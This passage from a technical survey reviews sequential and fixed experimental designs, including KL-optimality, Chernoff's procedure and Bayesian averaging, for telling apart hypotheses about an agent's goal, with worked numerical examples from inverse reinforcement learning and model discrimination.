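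The closest work on agents is in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Its methods usually consider a range of possible rewards instead of two fixed goals, and the demonstrator is often a human expert. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) shows why the choice of environment matters. In a maze with three goal squares, the expert always goes to the nearest one, so repeating the same maze never reveals the other two. The paper's method picks the maze in which the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst.

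More recent methods measure information directly. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* chooses the demonstration with the largest expected information gain, averaged over a prior distribution of rewards, so it doesn't have to presume that any single goal is true. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses information gain to choose the expert's starting state, much like starting the agent in the right-hand branch of the fork.

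They also show that an earlier method, which looks for states where the expert's actions are hardest to predict, can fail completely. If two actions are equally good, the expert chooses between them at random, even when the experimenter knows the reward well. The method may then request demonstrations from the same useless state forever. KL-optimality avoids this mistake because a state where both hypotheses predict the same random choice adds nothing to the divergence.

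Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to classical optimal design. They measure how strongly a small change in the reward would alter the agent's behaviour in each environment. Up to a constant factor, this measure is the leading quadratic term of the trajectory divergence between two nearly identical rewards. Some reward changes don't affect behaviour in a given environment, so no amount of data from that environment can reveal them. CoinRun's training levels are an example of this problem.

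The rule selects the environment where a demonstration could add the most information about the reward. It is related to G- and D-optimality, two criteria for estimating parameters precisely. With 100 random mazes to choose from, one version of the rule was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes was after 100. It often chose mazes in which every goal was walled off. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that none of the squares it could reach was worth more than the others. The choice of environment made no difference when all the available ones were equivalent.

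An estimation design uses runs to learn everything unknown about the reward, while a discrimination design uses them to tell two named goals apart. Discrimination should need fewer runs if the experimenter has named the right goals. But Villin and colleagues can consider any reward built from a known set of features, so their method is less likely to miss a goal that nobody thought of. Their method assumes that the inverse temperature is known. If the assumed value is wrong, the guarantees include an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour.

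Other rules optimise for bad cases instead of averages. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) chooses between demonstrations from different environments by their worst-case information gain. Abdel Sadek and colleagues train an agent on the levels where its reward falls furthest short of the best possible. This finds levels that separate the intended goal from an unintended one, even if nobody has specified the unintended goal. In most of their experiments, this method picked such levels far more often than random sampling did. But in a game with keys and chests, one version estimated the best possible reward so poorly that the agent did worse than one trained on random levels.

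All of these approaches depend on conditions that may not hold outside small games. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the observer sees everything relevant and can design environments, and the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. The softmax relaxes only the requirement that the agent act optimally.

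The maze data in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* could provide a first test of KL-optimality on trained agents. The experiment tested 298 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with one pair per environment and 27,600 episodes per agent. It recorded which object each agent reached first, or whether it reached neither. The study used KL divergence to score its predictions but not to choose the mazes. For two fully specified hypotheses about an agent's preferences, a KL-optimal design would need only one of the 276 environments, and the existing records would show how often that environment led to the right hypothesis.

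## Choosing tests when neither hypothesis can be presumed true

An experimenter who sees each result before choosing the next test doesn't have to presume at the start which model is true. Müller and Ponce de Leon took this approach to the logit and probit curves in their 1993 working paper and in the published version, *Discrimination Between Two Binary Data Models* (1996). They assume that one of the two models is true but that nobody knows which. The experimenter specifies each model's S-shaped curve and the form of its linear predictor, then chooses a dose for one experimental unit, such as an animal, at a time.

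Sequential procedures usually follow Hunter and Reiner's rule of taking each new observation where the two fitted models differ most. With yes-or-no responses, that is the dose with the largest KL divergence between them. This divergence depends on which model is treated as true, so the experimenter still has to choose one at every step. For nested models, the larger one has to be presumed true. Non-nested models have no default choice, which is probably why Müller and Ponce de Leon give them a separate method.

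They used simulations to estimate how many observations the procedure needs for a given power, and compared the results with earlier methods, including designs that are optimal only for the right model and parameters. The three-dose logit design gives an idea of the numbers involved. Wiens derives a large-sample formula for the power of a test between two fully specified models,

$$\text{power}=\Phi\big(\sqrt{2nD}-z_\alpha\big),$$

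where $D$ is the design-averaged divergence and $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5 per cent false-positive rate. With $D=0.00185$ nats, 80 per cent power takes about 1,700 observations.

Stopping early would save many observations. Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test updates the odds after each observation and stops once they favor either model strongly enough. For the same error rates, it accepts the logit model at odds of 16 to 1 and the probit model at 4.75 to 1. With the same three doses, it would need an average of about 1,000 observations if the logit model is true and about 930 if the probit model is.

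This saving comes entirely from the stopping rule, because the doses stay the same. Naghshvar and Javidi's *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012) distinguishes between the gain from stopping early and the gain from choosing tests adaptively. For logit and probit, adapting to the more likely model can't add much, because the design for one is about 90 per cent efficient under the other. The larger benefit of adapting is that early results help to locate the doses with an 18, 82 and 99.7 per cent chance of a "yes", which the experimenter has to guess in a fixed design.

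### Chernoff's procedure

Herman Chernoff gave a general method in *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959) and explained the reasoning in a survey, *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (1973). The better test can depend on which hypothesis is true, as with tests B and C, so once the data strongly favour one hypothesis, the experimenter should use the test that is better under it.

The procedure repeats these steps:

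1. Find the hypothesis with the highest likelihood given all the results so far. If it has free parameters, use their best-fitting values.
2. Presume that this hypothesis is true, and compute the KL-optimal design against its rivals.
3. Draw the next test at random from that design, using its shares as probabilities.
4. Stop when the likelihood of the leading hypothesis is at least $1/c$ times that of its closest rival. Here $c$ is a small number that stands for the cost of one observation.

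The current estimates thus replace the nominal values, and the experimenter revises the presumption of truth after every result.

Nitinawarat and colleagues prove the main result for any finite number of fully specified hypotheses. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest probability of a wrong decision under any hypothesis. As $\varepsilon$ tends to zero, the expected number of observations when hypothesis $i$ is true is approximately

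$$\mathrm{E}_i[N]\approx\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\displaystyle\max_{\xi}\,\min_{j\neq i}\,\sum_x\xi(x)\,D\big(p_i(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_j(\cdot\mid x)\big)} .$$

The denominator is the largest attainable KL-criterion, taken over a list of rival hypotheses instead of the rival model's free parameters. No other procedure whose error probabilities tend to zero can improve on this leading term, whichever hypothesis is true. In the limit, an experimenter who does not know at the start which hypothesis is true therefore needs hardly more observations than one who presumed the right one.

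The theorem requires finitely many tests, and each result may depend only on the current test and the true hypothesis. The log-likelihood ratio must have a finite variance, so no hypothesis may rule out an outcome that another allows in the same test. Chernoff's original proof also requires every test to separate every pair of hypotheses to some degree. Under this condition, the chance that a wrong hypothesis is still ahead after $n$ runs falls exponentially with $n$. Wrong guesses then add a roughly fixed number of runs, which becomes negligible as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ grows. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Correlated Combinatorial Anomaly Detection* (2026) relies on the same argument in its proof.

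Later work relaxed some of these conditions. According to *Sequential Controlled Sensing for Composite Multihypothesis Testing* (2019), Bessler allowed more than two hypotheses and infinitely many tests. Albert allowed infinitely many possible parameter values in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature* (1961). But in this extension, the optimality result fails when hypotheses border on each other, because their predictions almost coincide near the border and the denominator approaches zero.

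Goal hypotheses with free inverse temperatures have this problem, because at $\beta=0$ both goals predict random choice. Kiefer and Sacks dealt with such cases by adding an *indifference zone*, a range of parameter values for which either verdict is acceptable. The zone could contain all inverse temperatures too small for an agent's goal to matter in practice.

If tests differ in cost, Chernoff recommends comparing information per unit of cost. In the three-action example, with goal 1 presumed true, test B yields 0.792 nats per run and test A yields 0.626, so B is preferable only if a run of it costs less than 1.26 times as much as a run of A. *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Non-Homogeneous Costs* (2025) studies how to minimise the total cost in this setting for a given error probability.

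### How an early wrong guess can stall the search

With two fully specified hypotheses, guessing wrongly which one is true only slows the experiment down. Any test with a positive divergence in one direction also has a positive divergence in the other, so the evidence still moves towards the true hypothesis on average. If a hypothesis has several versions, however, the procedure can end up repeating a poor test indefinitely.

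Suppose that a cleaning robot seeks either chargers or dirt. If it seeks chargers, it may or may not recognise a new model of charger. Test M has an old charger on the left, and test N has a new one. The probabilities of a left turn are:

| Hypothesis | Test M | Test N |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks chargers, recognises the new model | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Seeks chargers, doesn't recognise it | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Seeks dirt | 0.5 | 0.5 |

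If the robot is a charger-seeker that recognises the new model, test N yields 0.368 nats of evidence per run against the dirt hypothesis, and test M yields only 0.082. Reaching expected odds of 100 to 1 takes about 13 runs of N or 56 of M.

Suppose the first run is in test N and the robot turns right, which it does one time in ten. The true version then trails the non-recognising version by 5 to 1. If the robot doesn't recognise the new charger, test N can't distinguish it from a dirt-seeker, so the procedure chooses test M. It also chooses M whenever the dirt hypothesis leads, because only M separates dirt-seeking from both versions of charger-seeking. But the two versions make the same prediction in test M, so the 5-to-1 deficit never changes and the experimenter never returns to N. The experimenter will probably still identify the right goal, but the experiment takes more than four times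 as long as it should.

Nitinawarat and colleagues fix this with *forced exploration*. They choose a number $a>1$, and after runs 1, $a$, $a^2$, $a^3$ and so on, rounded up to whole numbers, they pick the next test uniformly at random. For $a=2$ this gives only ten forced runs in the first 1,000, so the loss of efficiency is negligible in a long experiment. The proof needs $a$ to be close enough to 1 that wrong guesses quickly stop occurring, but the forced runs still become an ever smaller share of the total. With this change, the theorem requires only that each pair of hypotheses has some test that separates it, rather than that every test separates every pair.

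In the robot example, three left turns in a row in test N would put the true version ahead again. With $a=2$, the first 56 runs include six forced ones, and on average three of those would be in N. The repair may therefore come too late to help much in an experiment of this length, and a smaller $a$ would be safer.

Kiefer and Sacks proposed a simpler two-stage procedure. The experimenter takes an initial sample that is large but still a small part of the total, estimates the truth from it, and then runs the best test for that estimate. Chernoff points out that this avoids the question of how to choose the early tests. He also criticises his own procedure for relying on an estimate from a few observations as much as on one from many, and calls the approach very coarse for moderate sample sizes.

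Simulations support his criticism. In *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968) simulated searches for the one coin in a group whose probability of heads differed from the others, stopping at likelihood odds of 99 to 1. In an example with three coins, Chernoff's procedure took 201 tosses on average. Box and Hill's method, which chooses the toss with the largest expected drop in uncertainty about the hypotheses, took 140, although asymptotic theory had predicted it would be only 80 per cent as efficient as Chernoff's. A modified version of Chernoff's procedure, which always tossed the coin with the second-highest likelihood of being the odd one, took 115.

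Choosing tests adaptively was still much better than choosing them at random. In another simulation by Meeter and colleagues, the odd coin came up heads 45 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. With three coins, Chernoff's procedure took 1,518 tosses on average, while picking coins at random took 2,695. With twelve coins, the averages were 6,060 and 24,206.

### Averaging the two directions in a fixed design

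An experimenter who has to fix the design in advance can instead average the design criterion over the models or parameter values that might be true. For a *partially Bayesian* design, Ponce de Leon and Atkinson presumed one model true but averaged the criterion over a prior distribution of its parameters. For a *fully Bayesian* design, they also assigned a probability to each model and averaged over which one is true. For yes-or-no responses, many of the priors in Ponce de Leon's thesis consist of nine parameter pairs, close together in some priors and widely spread in others.

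Tommasi and Lopez-Fidalgo extended the fully Bayesian version to any response distribution. Write $w$ for the prior probability of model 1. Their criterion is

$$\Phi(\xi)=w\,\mathrm{E}_{\theta_1}\big[I_{21}(\xi,\theta_1)\big]+(1-w)\,\mathrm{E}_{\theta_2}\big[I_{12}(\xi,\theta_2)\big],$$

where each expectation averages over a prior for the parameters of the model presumed true. The rival is fitted separately to every set of nominal values before the averaging. The criterion is concave, like the KL-criterion itself, so the usual optimality check and search algorithm still work. The computation is heavier, however. Dette and colleagues point out that every point of the prior needs its own numerical minimisation. Nine points for each of two models mean 18 fits for every design the algorithm considers.

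A plain average can also favour one direction just because its divergences are larger. Suppose tests G and H each have two actions. In G, the first action has probability 0.2 under goal 1 and one in a million under goal 2. In H, the first action has probability 0.8 under goal 1 and 0.2 under goal 2.

| Test | KL if goal 1 is true | KL if goal 2 is true | Plain average | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
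| G | 2.26 | 0.22 | 1.24 | 63% |
| H | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 68% |

With equal weights, G scores best on the plain average of the two divergences, even though it is only 27 per cent efficient if goal 2 is true. Tommasi and Lopez-Fidalgo therefore also give a standardised criterion, which converts the divergences to efficiencies to allow for their different magnitudes. H scores best on the average of these efficiencies.

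Standardising reduces the influence of very small probabilities but doesn't remove it. If the first action in test G had a probability of one in a billion under goal 2, G's divergence under goal 1 would rise to 3.64 nats. H's efficiency under goal 1 would then fall from 37 to 23 per cent, and G would have the higher average again.

Another way to combine the directions is the geometric mean of efficiencies, which Deldossi and colleagues used for the copulas. Müller and Harman trace it to a 2008 paper by Atkinson in *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination* (2018). They also list a method that builds a design by alternating between the two presumptions.

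### The three agent tests again

For tests A, B and C with both goals fully specified, standardising makes no difference, because the largest divergence is 0.792 nats in both directions. If goal 1 has probability $w$, the averages are

$$\text{A: }0.626,\qquad \text{B: }0.327+0.465\,w,\qquad \text{C: }0.792-0.465\,w .$$

The fixed design therefore uses test A when $w$ is between 0.36 and 0.64, test B when $w$ is higher and test C when it is lower. Choosing the test that is best under one goal makes sense only if the experimenter is fairly confident about that goal.

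Chernoff's procedure uses test B when goal 1 is ahead, test C when goal 2 is ahead, and a coin toss to choose between them when the odds are even. The table compares it with repeating one test until the odds for either goal reach 100 to 1. The approximate figures are $\ln 100$ divided by the divergence. The exact figures also account for early wrong guesses and for overshoot, the amount by which the last result carries the log-odds past the threshold.

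| Rule | Approximate runs, goal 1 true | Approximate runs, goal 2 true | Exact average, goal 1 true | Exact average, goal 2 true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat A | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Repeat B | 5.8 | 14.1 | 7.6 | 15.2 |
| Repeat C | 14.1 | 5.8 | 15.2 | 7.6 |
| Switch between B and C | 5.8 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

In practice, switching takes two more runs on average than simply repeating test A, although by the approximation it should be as good as knowing the goal in advance. One reason is that the odds often stay near even at the start, and the experimenter uses the wrong test for about three runs. Test B also needs two jumps to reach 100 to 1, since one jump from even odds gives at most 30 to 1. The second jump usually takes the odds far past the threshold, so switching ends with the wrong goal in about 0.2 per cent of experiments, compared with 0.7 per cent for repeating A.

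Switching saves runs only when the experimenter demands much stronger evidence. For odds of 1,000 to 1, switching and repeating A both take about 12 runs. For odds of a million to 1, switching takes about 21 runs and repeating A takes 24.

Box and Hill's method would have chosen test A throughout. Meeter and colleagues show that with two hypotheses it maximises the sum of the two divergences, whatever the current odds. That sum is 1.25 nats for A and 1.12 for B and C. They present this as a possible weakness, since the method ignores what the data have already shown about the two hypotheses. Here, ignoring the odds is an advantage when they are moderate, as it was with the three coins.

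The experimenter can also recompute the average after each run, using the current probability of goal 1 as $w$. This rule uses A while the odds are below about 1.8 to 1, then changes to B or C. Starting from even odds, it takes about 8.6 runs to reach 100 to 1. It avoids some of the early mistakes of Chernoff's procedure, but at this threshold it doesn't beat repeating A.

### Parallel runs and agents that change

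With two fully specified hypotheses and a fixed number of runs, choosing tests adaptively does not improve the best error rate, as the three-action example showed. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) cites this result to explain that the gains in its own setting come, among other sources, from stopping early and choosing follow-ups based on earlier reports. Even an experimenter who always uses test A gains from stopping early. Repeating A until the odds reach 100 to 1 takes 7.9 runs on average and gives the wrong answer 0.7 per cent of the time. Achieving the same error rate with a fixed number of runs takes about 19 runs.

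But the fixed design's 19 runs can all happen at once if the experimenter can copy the agent. If each run takes a day, the fixed design then takes one day and the sequential one about eight. A fixed design is also easier to plan when someone has to build each environment or book the equipment in advance.

Sequential testing also requires an agent that stays the same. The theorem assumes that earlier runs don't affect the result of a test, and this assumption fails if the agent learns during the experiment or remembers them. Restoring a saved copy before each run solves this for many artificial agents, though not for one that its developer keeps updating. A fixed design has the same problem if one agent does all the runs in turn, but running identical copies in parallel avoids it.

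Repeating a test is useful only if the agent's choices vary, because an agent that always takes the same action in the same state gives no new evidence on the second run. Chernoff makes a similar point about medical diagnosis, where repeating a test is useless except to correct for experimental error. If the agent's choices don't vary, the experimenter has to change the environment in ways that leave both hypotheses' predictions unchanged, or use a different test.

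Testing in batches is a compromise. Following Kiefer and Sacks, the experimenter could run test A on several copies in parallel, then run a second batch of test B or C, depending on which goal looks more likely. The first batch shouldn't be too small, because choosing the more likely goal after only four runs of A is wrong 13 per cent of the time.
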